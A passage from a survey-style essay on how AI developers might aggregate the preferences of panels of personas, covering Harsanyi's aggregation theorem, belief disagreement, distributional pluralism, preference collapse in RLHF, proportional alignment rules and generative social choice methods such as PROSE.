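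This can change which outcome is best. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have 5 units of welfare with one in which the first has 10 and the second has none. Total welfare is the same, but if each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, the utilities add up to 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one. The theorem would then support prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to the worse off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem is still important because it links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. To reach utilitarianism, one must also assume that gambling one's whole welfare on double or nothing is exactly as good as keeping it, which is hard to believe at first sight.

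In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, the meaning of "well-being" determined which of two lives was better but not by how much. Harsanyi therefore couldn't have confused utility with some other exact quantity, and was free to use lotteries to make the word precise. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They think the critics showed only that these utilities might not measure welfare, and that further axioms can link the two.

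A developer can avoid part of this dispute. If the developer only wants the model never to choose a gamble that everyone on the panel would reject, it doesn't matter whether utility measures welfare. But the developer still has to pick weights, and it is hard to see how to do that without some view of who gains more from each outcome.

A more practical problem is that utilities fitted by a Bradley-Terry model aren't von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The gaps between them reflect how consistently a persona chooses, and need not match which gambles it would accept. Suppose one persona's fitted utilities for A, B and C are 2.4, 1 and 0, and another's are 0, 1 and 2.4. Suppose also that both are cautious, and would rather have B for certain than toss a coin between A and C. The mean utilities are 1.2 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C. A model that maximizes expected mean utility will therefore choose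 the coin toss over B, even though both personas prefer B. Harsanyi's theorem is supposed to rule out choices that everyone disapproves of in this way.

### Putting the axioms to personas

To rely on the theorem, a developer must ask personas about lotteries. The votes in *Utility Engineering* aren't enough, because the simulated citizens compared outcomes that the published examples describe as certain, and each citizen answered only one question.

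Asking personas about lotteries would be feasible. Once a persona has named its best and worst outcomes, the developer can ask it to choose between each remaining outcome for certain and a lottery over those two, adjusting the odds until the persona is indifferent. Seven questions narrow the odds to within one percentage point. For 373 outcomes this takes about 2,600 questions per persona, or roughly a million for 200 personas if each question is asked in both orders. That is fewer than the 2.5 million votes the same panel would need to answer the original list of pairwise questions. But a persona that answers inconsistently would need many more questions, and one early mistake would confine the rest of the search to the wrong range.

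The answers may also fail to satisfy the axioms. GPT-5.4, answering as itself, often showed no stronger preference for an outcome after Ajayi and colleagues improved it, and a persona played by such a model may well do no better. Completeness is a particular worry. A persona that picks the same letter in both orders counts as indifferent, but it might instead be unable to compare the two outcomes, in which case Pareto indifference would not apply.

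The theorem can be extended to people who can't compare everything. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) give each person a set of utilities. The person ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q only if p's expected utility is at least as high as q's under every utility in the set. They require that if nobody finds p at least as good as q, the group doesn't either. If everyone clearly ranks some pair of outcomes the same way, the group also has a set of utilities, and for every choice of one utility from each person, that set must contain a weighted sum of the chosen utilities. The group will therefore sometimes reserve judgment. This represents a hesitant panel more faithfully, but it doesn't supply a single target utility. A developer could train only on the comparisons that come out the same under all the group's utilities.

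### Personas with different beliefs

In Harsanyi's lotteries, everyone accepts the stated probabilities, but real people often disagree about what will happen as well as about what is desirable. Mongin and Pivato describe two people, here called Carl and Dana, considering a policy whose effect depends on which of two states of the world is true. Carl thinks the first state is 60% likely, and Dana thinks the second is. The policy raises each person's utility by 20 units in the state that person expects and lowers it by 10 in the other. Both expect to gain 8 units, so both prefer the policy to doing nothing, but only because each thinks the other is mistaken. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity.

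In Mongin and Pivato's example, the total is positive in both states. If the loss is 22 instead of 10, each person still expects a gain, now 3.2, but their combined loss is 2 in both states. A group that adds up utilities within each state then has to reject the policy, even though respecting unanimous preferences would require accepting it.

Mongin proved in 1995 that this conflict is general. He used Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which each person's choices reveal their own probabilities. Suppose two people and their group all satisfy Savage's axioms, the group respects unanimous preferences, and the two people rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then the two people can't differ in both their utilities and their probabilities. If they did, the group would need to give Carl's utility more weight in the state he thinks likely and Dana's more weight in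 the other, but Savage's axioms require it to value an outcome the same way in every state. There are exceptions with more than two people, but nothing suggests that a panel would be one.

The problem remains even if personas only compare outcomes described as certain, because descriptions leave out a lot. A persona that judges a national carbon tax must first guess what the tax would do. Mongin and Pivato report a similar point from the philosophers Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, who argue that what counts as an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. *Utility Engineering* even prompted personas to consider the beliefs and biases associated with their profiles. An average of such personas' utilities therefore mixes what citizens want with the beliefs the model attributes to them.

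Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked what an AI system should do for people who disagree in this way and keep disagreeing. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet in advance, and no fixed weights on their utilities can produce it.

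Critch and Russell proved that if a policy can't be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off, judged by each person's own beliefs, it must change the weights on their utilities over time. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had given to what the system has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thought a red cake was nine times as likely as Bob did, then observing a red cake leaves her with nine times his weight.

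This makes sense for companies or states negotiating over a shared system, since it gives each a reason to sign. It is an unappealing way to represent a public, because citizens who made poor predictions would gradually lose influence over the model, even on questions unrelated to those predictions. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's utilities with a single set of probabilities, such as the AI system's own. For a panel, that would mean giving all personas the same account of what each outcome involves and asking only how much they value it. This seems the better approach, although the developer then decides the disputed facts.

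Differences in patience cause a related failure. Pitis considers an agent that adds up two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 a day but loses half its value with each day of delay, while work is worth 0.3 a day and loses only a tenth. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, which is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working from the start. But when tomorrow comes, the best plan is again to play first and work later, so the agent plays every day and gets only 1.00. A model that planned over time for a panel of young and old personas could make the same mistake.

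### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the group satisfies the axioms. Suppose a benefit worth 1 unit of utility can go to Ann or to Bob. One policy gives it to Ann, and the other tosses a coin. The expected total is 1 in both cases, so a group that adds up utilities is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake". A group that is indifferent between giving the benefit to Ann and giving it to Bob violates independence if it prefers the coin toss.

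Harsanyi gave two answers. The first was that choices made for society should meet the same standards of rationality as individual choices. Sen replied that this begs the question, since Diamond's example is a reason to doubt those standards. Harsanyi's second answer was that Ann and Bob have already been through a "great lottery of life", in which each could have turned out to be the other, so giving the benefit directly to Ann isn't unfair. This answer depends on treating a lottery over who one is like any other lottery, which Simon Grant and his co-authors reject. It is also unlikely to satisfy Bob, who never had a chance at this benefit.

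Another way out is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair coin toss is a different outcome from being passed over. *Fairness and risk attitudes* grants that Diamond's judgment requires some care in describing outcomes, but notes that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them or whether one can do so consistently.

People who care about equal results rather than equal chances object instead to Pareto indifference. In the five-outcome table, a coin toss between A and D always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while a coin toss between B and C always leaves one with everything and the other with nothing. The proof requires the group to be indifferent between the two tosses, but an egalitarian will prefer the first, even though neither Ann nor Bob does.

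Diamond's objection somewhat favours training on vote shares. A model that samples its answers from the shares sometimes gives the answer an outvoted minority prefers, while a model that always picks the answer with the highest mean utility may never do so. Choosing at random can be fair when the question is who should receive a kidney, but it seems merely inconsistent when the question is whether to reduce poverty.

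### The case against aggregate preferences as a target

The LessWrong post uses the theorem to argue that adding a separate term for equality to an AI system's utility risks a choice that everyone opposes, and that people's aversion to risk already accounts for equality's value. The logic is sound given the axioms, but a rule that could make such a choice might rarely do so in practice, and someone who cares enough about equality might accept that risk.

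Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumptions instead. They argue that people often can't compare two options because their values conflict, and that a rational agent need not satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Comparing one person's gains with another's requires a moral justification that utility theory doesn't provide. If they are right, the theorem doesn't show that departing from a weighted sum is a mistake.

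Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also ask which preferences should go into the sum. Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to people's preferences about their own welfare, but surveys often collect something else. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. The average of these answers may be a fair guide to users' immediate enjoyment, but a poor guide to what they would approve of after considering the law and the stories' authors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

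This problem is severe for a panel of personas, because its questions mix outcomes such as receiving $500,000 with outcomes such as a fall in global poverty. Adding up both kinds of answer can also count some people's welfare more than once. If Ann's utility rises when Bob does well, his welfare enters the total through both her utility and his own, so well-liked groups get extra weight.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards suited to their roles and negotiated by the people they affect, rather than aggregate preferences. Some of their reasons concern a single powerful system that plans for all of humanity. They consider such planning computationally intractable, and building such a system against the interests of any developer able to do it. These reasons are weaker objections to using a panel to adjust the preferences of one assistant among many. Their doubts about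 comparing people's utilities apply to both cases.

Negotiated standards also have to deal with disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on norms than on a ranking of all outcomes, and where people have not agreed, they would allow systems to follow norms that people would hypothetically accept. Easier agreement is plausible for broad prohibitions, but for contested norms someone must still work out what the parties would accept. A developer who used personas to do this would again need a rule for combining their answers.

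## Keeping the spread of opinion instead of one position

Majority labels and mean utilities both give a model one position on every question, however evenly the panel divides. Some researchers think the model should reflect the division. If 60% of the panel prefers A to B, they want a model that chooses A about 60% of the time, because always choosing A would misrepresent a divided public.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define this idea in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model is distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as members of a chosen population are. For questions with two answers, the panel's vote shares are a target of this kind.

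Sorensen and colleagues distinguish this distributional approach from two other ways of respecting disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of political ideas that a public finds acceptable), presents every reasonable answer in the same reply. A steerable model adopts whatever viewpoint someone specifies. Suppose a user asks whether a country should tax carbon, and 60% of the population thinks it should. A distributional model argues for the tax in six conversations out of ten and against it in four. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out both cases every time, and a steerable model answers as a libertarian or a green if the user asks it to.

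Training a model to present several views is no longer hard. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to do it with a single small model, whereas an earlier system had to merge the outputs of several models. But presenting several views requires long replies, so this approach can't determine how a model should answer an A-or-B question. The panel depends on steerability, since each persona is a model steered toward one person's views, but steerability can't determine the answer either until someone picks the viewpoint. The distributional target is therefore the main alternative to a single position for utility editing.

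### Two targets for a 60–40 question

The cross-entropy loss from *Utility Engineering* works with either a majority label or a vote share as its target. On a question that splits the panel 60–40, the target p is 1 for a majority label and 0.6 for a vote share.

| Model's probability of choosing A | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
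| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Training on the majority label always pushes the model toward more certainty, because the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1. If the vote share is the target instead, the loss is lowest at 0.60 and rises steeply beyond it. The loss never reaches zero, because no single probability can match every vote of a divided panel.

Whether to keep the spread of opinion matters even to a developer who wants a single utility in the end. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to vote shares ranks outcomes by their Borda points, which made B the winner in the ten-persona panel. Halpern and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that replacing the vote shares with majority labels before fitting produces the Copeland rule instead. That rule ranks outcomes by the number of head-to-head contests they win, which makes A the winner in the same panel.

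### A mixture of utilities

A model can match every vote share and still have no coherent utility. For example, no set of Bradley-Terry utilities reproduces the ten-persona panel's three vote shares. The Thurstone model can't reproduce them either, even though it allows each outcome its own amount of noise.

A mixture of utilities can reproduce all three shares exactly, and each utility in it is coherent. The model could pick a utility at random, taking P's with probability 0.6, Q's with 0.3 and R's with 0.1, and then follow it.

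Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, turn this into a training method for chatbot replies. They look for a small set of reward functions, each of which scores replies as a utility scores outcomes, and give each one a weight. The mixture's predicted share for reply x over reply y is

p̂(x, y) = the total weight of the reward functions that score x above y

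The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over all questions, where p is the share of real people who prefer x. A mixture with zero error is perfectly pairwise calibrated.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small mixture of reward functions can come close to matching the share of people who hold each opinion. If the mixture gives equal weight to the reward functions of k people drawn at random, its predicted share on any question is the result of a poll of those k people. The expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share, so it is at most 1/(4k). At least one such draw must do as well as the average draw, so 25 reward functions can keep the typical error to 10 percentage points, and 100 can keep it to 5, however many people or questions there are. But no efficient algorithm can find a mixture that matches every share exactly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists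 doubt. This holds even with a single prompt and perfectly known shares.

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the mixture one reward function at a time:

1. Fit a reward function to the vote shares.
2. Subtract the mixture's predicted shares from the real ones to see where it is still wrong.
3. Fit another reward function to those errors.
4. Recompute all the weights, and repeat from step 2.

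They built mixtures of eight reward functions this way from Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, on four datasets in which several judges had compared the same replies. On new prompts, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single one, and the gains tapered off at around six.

This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. A single reward function always predicts that everyone prefers the same reply, so its squared error on a 60–40 question is at least 0.16. Predicting a 50–50 split gives an error of only 0.01. Predicting 50–50 on every question beats the best single reward function whenever the majority averages less than 75% of the votes, and it averages 63% in the MultiPref dataset and 74% in HelpSteer2. The result is more impressive for PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, where the majority averages 76% and 84%. A single utility that yields probabilities, such as a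 Bradley-Terry utility, would be a more informative comparison.

It is also unclear how much real disagreement the mixtures preserved. For a few prompts, Halpern and colleagues show the reply that each of the first five reward functions ranked highest. All five replies to a question about whether the Bible is based on facts are hedged, and they differ mainly in tone and emphasis. This is reassuring if the worry is extremism, but less so if the aim is to represent people with opposite views.

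Pairwise votes also don't determine which mixture is the true one. If the ten personas were replaced with five who rank the outcomes A, B, C, one who ranks them A, C, B, and four who rank them B, C, A, every vote share would stay the same, but C would no longer be anyone's favourite. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any mixture that fits the votes, since their method doesn't use the identities of the judges. A developer with a panel of personas can avoid the limit by having each persona answer the whole list and using the personas' own utilities as the mixture.

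### How training can erase the minority

Training can lose the panel's disagreement even when it has been recorded accurately. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. If 51% of people prefer reply A, an accurate reward model scores A slightly higher than B. A language model that simply maximizes this score will always give A, so the other 49%'s preference has no effect on its replies.

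Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this doesn't solve the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. With a perfect Bradley-Terry reward, the best solution satisfies

new odds of A over B = original odds × (vote odds)^(1/β)

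If 60% of people prefer A to B, the vote odds for A are 1.5. With a neutral original model, β = 1 gives A a probability of 60%, β = 0.5 gives 69%, and β = 0.1 gives 98%. If the original model instead chose A only 20% of the time, β = 1 gives A 27%, although most people prefer it. The reward model is perfect in all these cases, so better data wouldn't help.

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more replies. Maximizing expected reward plus entropy makes the probability of each reply proportional to e raised to its reward, which gives exactly 60% here. They tested a version of this on two small models. The divergence between the model's probabilities and those implied by the reward fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so much of the mismatch remains.

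Ordinary alignment training also appears to narrow the range of opinions a model expresses. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after alignment on questions from international surveys, measuring how far each model's answers were from the public's on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. By comparison, the American and Japanese publics are 0.26 apart. GPT-3 hardly changed on the US questions, and on a personality test its aligned version was closer to people than the original. These models are old, and the comparison doesn't isolate which part of the training narrowed the answers.

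Mazeika and colleagues avoided preference collapse because they trained their model directly on the vote shares and never maximized a reward. A developer who fitted a reward to the same votes and then used reinforcement learning could easily cause it.

### Population-proportional alignment

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for a different kind of proportionality, in which the probability of choosing each option matches the share of people who rank it first. In the ten-persona panel, this means choosing A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The rule that social choice theorists call random dictatorship achieves this exactly by drawing a persona at random and choosing its favourite.

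Pairwise votes alone can't tell a developer what those probabilities should be. The two ten-persona panels above have identical vote shares, but C is the favourite of 10% of one and 0% of the other. The votes do set upper limits, because anyone who ranks an option first votes for it in every comparison. An option's share of first places therefore can't exceed its lowest vote share, which Kim and colleagues call u. Their rule makes each option's probability proportional to its u:

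π(x) = u(x) / (sum of u over all options)

In the ten-persona panel, A's lowest share is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is 10%. These add up to 110%, so the rule divides each by 1.1 and chooses A 55% of the time, B 36% and C 9%. Each option's probability is at least 91% (1/1.1) of its share of first places. With only two options, the rule reproduces the vote shares exactly.

The rule also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up 30% of the population can't push its favourite above 65%, whatever it reports. Under majority voting, a group of that size can sometimes decide the result outright.

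Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee every group even a fraction of its proportional share while also always choosing the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. They therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the rule from proportional choice to always picking the option with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

A test of the proportional rule used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The baselines were standard reinforcement learning from human feedback and Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no rival beats on average and corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries. Films picked by these methods beat a randomly chosen film in 78% and 77% of comparisons, but each method gave no chance to at least one film that somebody ranked first. The proportional rule gave every film a chance of being picked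 equal to at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, but its picks beat a random film in only 60% of comparisons.

The gains were smaller with language models. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the simulated colour preferences of 1,000 people and compared their rule with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

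| Test | Method | Win rate against the original model | Lowest fraction of its share that any group received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 62% | 9% |
| Favourite colours | Direct preference optimization | 86% | 0% |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 76% | 14% |
| Level of expertise | Direct preference optimization | 77% | 13% |
| Writing style | Proportional | 84% | 50% |
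| Writing style | Direct preference optimization | 85% | 38% |

In the colour test, the proportional model scored much lower on popularity, and at least one colour still received only 9% of its share. For expertise and style, GPT-4.1 both supplied the comparisons and classified the model's replies, and Kim and colleagues think its errors obscured the effect. Neither they nor Halpern and colleagues trained the same model on majority labels and on vote shares in their experiments. Comparing the two directly would be the most useful test for utility editing.

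### The case for one position

The simplest objection is that an agent that acts once has to pick one option, such as building a dam or not building it. Suppose the panel splits 60–40. If the agent chooses at random in proportion to the votes, then 40% of the time it does what most of the panel opposes. This satisfies 52% of the panel on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always following the majority satisfies 60%. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves more generally that, on yes-or-no issues, following the majority in a large enough sample of votes comes close to maximizing average agreement with the whole population.

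Defenders of the spread can reply that other things matter besides average agreement. A model may make the same kind of choice millions of times, and if it always follows the majority, the same 40% may lose every time. Majority labels are also sensitive to small shifts in opinion. When support for A falls from 51% to 49%, a majority label reverses the model's behaviour, while a vote share changes it by two points. This sensitivity is a serious concern for small panels, which often get close majorities wrong.

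Randomizing is a poor way to serve a minority if the model can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally large groups, each of which gets 1 unit of utility from its favourite reply and 0 from the other group's. Any random mix given to everyone yields an average of 0.5, whereas giving each group its favourite yields 1. They also tested a method that uses people's group memberships on real ratings of four coffees. The best fixed mix would have given the worst-served group 8% more utility than their method did, and 28% more than Nash learning, which gives everyone the same mix. So for coffee, and for much of what chatbots write, tailoring replies to each group is better than randomizing. Tailoring doesn't help with outcomes that everyone shares, such as a national carbon tax.

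Random choice looks worst when the stakes are high. If 5% of a panel favours something cruel, a model that reproduces the spread will choose it one time in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers, although someone then has to decide what counts as reasonable. They also accept that randomness is undesirable wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control. Supporters of the spread can rule out rare cruel choices with a fixed list of prohibitions, but when a grave question divides the public 60–40, the model would still be choosing between the two sides at random.

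Sampling can also make a model inconsistent over time. Suppose a dam requires two decisions, one to start it and one to finish it, and the panel splits 60–40 in favour on both. A model that samples each decision separately has a 24% chance of starting the dam and then abandoning it, which nobody wants. A mixture of utilities avoids this if the model draws one utility at the start and follows it for the whole project. The model then has a 60% chance of finishing the dam and a 40% chance of never starting it. Its choices are coherent within each project, but which utility each project gets is still random.

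Finally, vote shares mix real disagreement with noise. Suppose every persona on a panel slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time. A gets the same vote share as it would from a panel in which six personas firmly prefer A and four firmly prefer B. But the first panel has no disagreement to preserve, so a model that represented it well would always choose A. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent public from one evenly split between strong feelings.

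Some of this noise doesn't affect which mixture fits best. In their work on calibration, Halpern and colleagues show that having only a few voters per question adds the same constant to every mixture's expected error. The noise in each persona's own answers doesn't cancel out when mixtures are compared, but a developer can measure it by asking the same question twice. Hesitant personas would repeat their answer only 52% of the time, while firm ones always would. *Utility Engineering* collects each vote only once, so its data can't distinguish hesitant personas from firm ones.

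### Answering questions and taking actions

The case for keeping the spread is much stronger for questions of opinion than for actions. A researcher who uses a model to pilot a survey wants to know the distribution of answers, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism with uses like this in mind. If a user asks what the public thinks about a carbon tax, the model can say, for example, that 60% support it, and doesn't need to draw an answer at random. If a user asks what the model itself thinks, drawing an opinion at random seems worse than setting out both sides. Halpern and colleagues likewise say that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the public's views.

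Utility editing blurs this distinction. The training questions look like an opinion survey, but their purpose is to change how the model acts. An agent that plans ahead has to weigh outcomes against each other, and a developer who infers utilities from the edited model's choices will turn disagreement into weak preference. Under Bradley-Terry, if the panel splits 60–40 for A over B, the utility gap is 0.4, while a 90–10 split on another pair of outcomes gives a gap of 2.2. If the agent treats these as ordinary utilities, it will always choose A over B when nothing else is at stake, so keeping the spread doesn't help the minority. But it will also give up A for a 20% chance of securing the outcome that 90% of the panel prefers. That may be sensible if the panel is nearly indifferent between A and B, but if six personas consider A essential and four consider it terrible, the agent is trivializing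 a question that all ten think is grave.

A developer could instead keep the vote shares as a record of where the panel disagrees, and let the agent act on its own only where the majority is large. On closer questions, the agent would ask a person or leave things as they are. This approach avoids both random choices and false indifference, and it seems the best use of the spread for an agent. However, on every close question it favours whoever prefers the status quo.

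## Generative social choice: writing new options for the panel to judge

Votes, averages and mixtures all start from a prewritten list of outcomes. If most of the panel would accept a compromise that isn't on the list, no aggregation rule will find it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2016 Brexit referendum as an example. Voters could only keep the status quo or break with the European Union, even though an intermediate option might have had much more support.

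Fish and colleagues propose generative social choice, in which a language model writes new statements and predicts how strongly each person would agree with them. The output is a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the group. They designed the method for real people who have described their views in their own words, but a persona's profile and answers give the model the same kind of material.

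### Two queries and an algorithm

The method uses a language model for two tasks. In a discriminative query, the model predicts one person's rating of one statement. In a generative query, it receives a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. The statement only has to please one person when r is 1, but when r is the size of the group, the aim is to make the lowest rating as high as possible.

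To represent 100 people with five statements, the algorithm sets r to 20 and works as follows:

1. Write the statement with the highest possible 20th-best rating among the people who remain.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Remove the 20 people who rate it highest, since it now represents them.
4. Repeat until nobody remains.

### Justified representation

Suppose a panel has n people and a slate has k statements. The slate satisfies justified representation if every group of at least n/k people (20 here) who would all approve the same statement includes at least one person who approves something on the slate.

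Suppose 62 of the 100 want a carbon tax, 23 want subsidies for clean energy but no tax, and 15 want no climate policy. People approve only statements that match their own position. The five most popular statements would all be for the tax, and that slate fails because the 23 supporters of subsidies get nothing. Replacing one of the five with a statement for subsidies fixes this. The 15 who want no climate policy are too few to have a claim to a statement of their own.

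This condition is weak, since a slate with one statement for the tax, one for subsidies and three against any climate policy also passes. Fish and colleagues use a stronger version, balanced justified representation. It requires a way to match each person to one statement, with 20 people per statement, so that no group of 20 or more has a justified complaint. A group has such a complaint if all its members would give some statement at least a certain rating, and each of them rates their own matched statement below that. Two statements for the tax can be matched to only 40 of its 62 supporters, which leaves 22 with a complaint. So at least three of the five statements must support the tax, and at least one must support subsidies.

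The algorithm always meets this stronger condition if the model answers both queries perfectly. To see why, suppose that 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or more, but the algorithm matched each of them to a statement they rate below 5. Just before the algorithm removed the first of these people, all 20 were still available, so some possible statement had a 20th-best rating of at least 5. The generative query must have found one at least that good, and the 20 people whom the algorithm then removed all rated it 5 or more. They included the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption. The argument covers every statement that anyone could write, not just the options on a ballot.

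However, the last statement can be a poor one. In the climate example, the first four rounds leave two supporters of the tax, three supporters of subsidies and the 15 opponents. The fifth statement has to suit the least satisfied of these 20, so it will probably be a bland statement about stable energy bills, even though a plain rejection of climate policy would please 15 of them.

Generative queries are also hard to scale because each one has to include information about everyone in the group. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query can cover only 16 people, no algorithm can guarantee representation when choosing five statements for 100 people. Their proof relies on contrived preferences, in which almost any small group has a statement that only its members like. If preferences are less complicated, the model can write for a random sample of people, and the sample doesn't have to grow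 with the population.

### A test on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents to describe their views on abortion and rate how well five example statements captured those views, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a person's answers and four of their ratings, and it predicted the fifth with an average error of 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 87% of the time.

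GPT-4o was worse at generative queries. It could write a statement for a group of like-minded people, but it struggled to identify such groups. The team therefore used a clustering algorithm to form the groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

Three of the five statements on the resulting slate were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but would keep it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents then rated the slate, and the team matched 20 of them to each statement to maximize the average rating, which was 5.31. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

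These results are strong, but the algorithm may explain little of them. When GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements from a single prompt, the average rating was 5.15, and 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. Much of the success seems to come from offering five varied statements and matching people to ones they like. The algorithm's slate did look more proportional. The largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other slate, in the sense that balanced justified representation requires, had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the single-prompt slate, both well below 20.

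### PROSE and the word budget

Someone has to choose the number of statements before running this algorithm, without knowing whether opinion falls into three camps or nine. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) instead limits the total number of words and gives each person control of an equal share. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so 16 people who like the same 32-word statement can put it on the slate, and a camp of five can add a ten-word statement.

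Their system, PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine), starts at the highest rating. It asks GPT-4o for a statement of limited length that as many of the remaining people as possible would rate that highly. If the supporters' combined shares of the slate's total word limit cover the statement's length, PROSE adds it to the slate and removes the people whose shares it used. Otherwise it tries other lengths, and then a lower rating.

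The guarantee also changed, because the earlier one fails if the model makes mistakes. Suppose that predicted ratings are wrong by at most one point, and that each new statement wins at least 80% of the support that the best possible statement would have won. If the model makes no other errors, a group must be 25% larger for the guarantee to apply, so the group of 16 in the example would need 20 people. The guaranteed rating also drops by two points. If all 20 would rate some 32-word statement at 5 or more, at least one of them is matched to a statement that they rate at 3 or more. This is a weak guarantee on a six-point scale, but Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce the two-point loss.

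They tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. In the table, "single prompt" means GPT-4o read everyone's text and wrote the whole slate at once. Ratings run from 1 to 6. A violation is a statement that a large enough group could justifiably demand. The percentages are shares of 100 statements sampled from those PROSE generated along the way.

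| Dataset | Mean rating, PROSE | Mean rating, single prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all scores equally common | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, extreme and middle scores only | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE did better on every dataset, but the ratings came from GPT-4o, not from patients or residents. GPT-4o was given a more elaborate prompt than the one PROSE uses for its own predictions. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two sets of predictions correlate rather weakly, and take this as a sign that the test is independent. But both are meant to predict the same people's ratings, so weak agreement also means that at least one of them is inaccurate. On the obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any reviews scored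 3.15, only 0.24 points below PROSE.

### One statement for the whole group

Other systems try to write a single statement that everyone can accept. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained to mediate discussions of social and political questions (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member of a group writes an opinion, the system drafts a group statement, and the members criticize the draft so that the system can revise it.

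*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two rounds of voting. In the first round, a language model writes 16 candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, which uses head-to-head majorities, then picks the winner. The system produces four winners this way. In the second round, the members rank these four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the final statement.

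In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to converge. This is the best evidence that real people like what a language model writes on a group's behalf. It doesn't show that the statements treat minorities fairly, and Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. For example, if the model writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority, the insulting statement wins whenever a slight majority prefers it.

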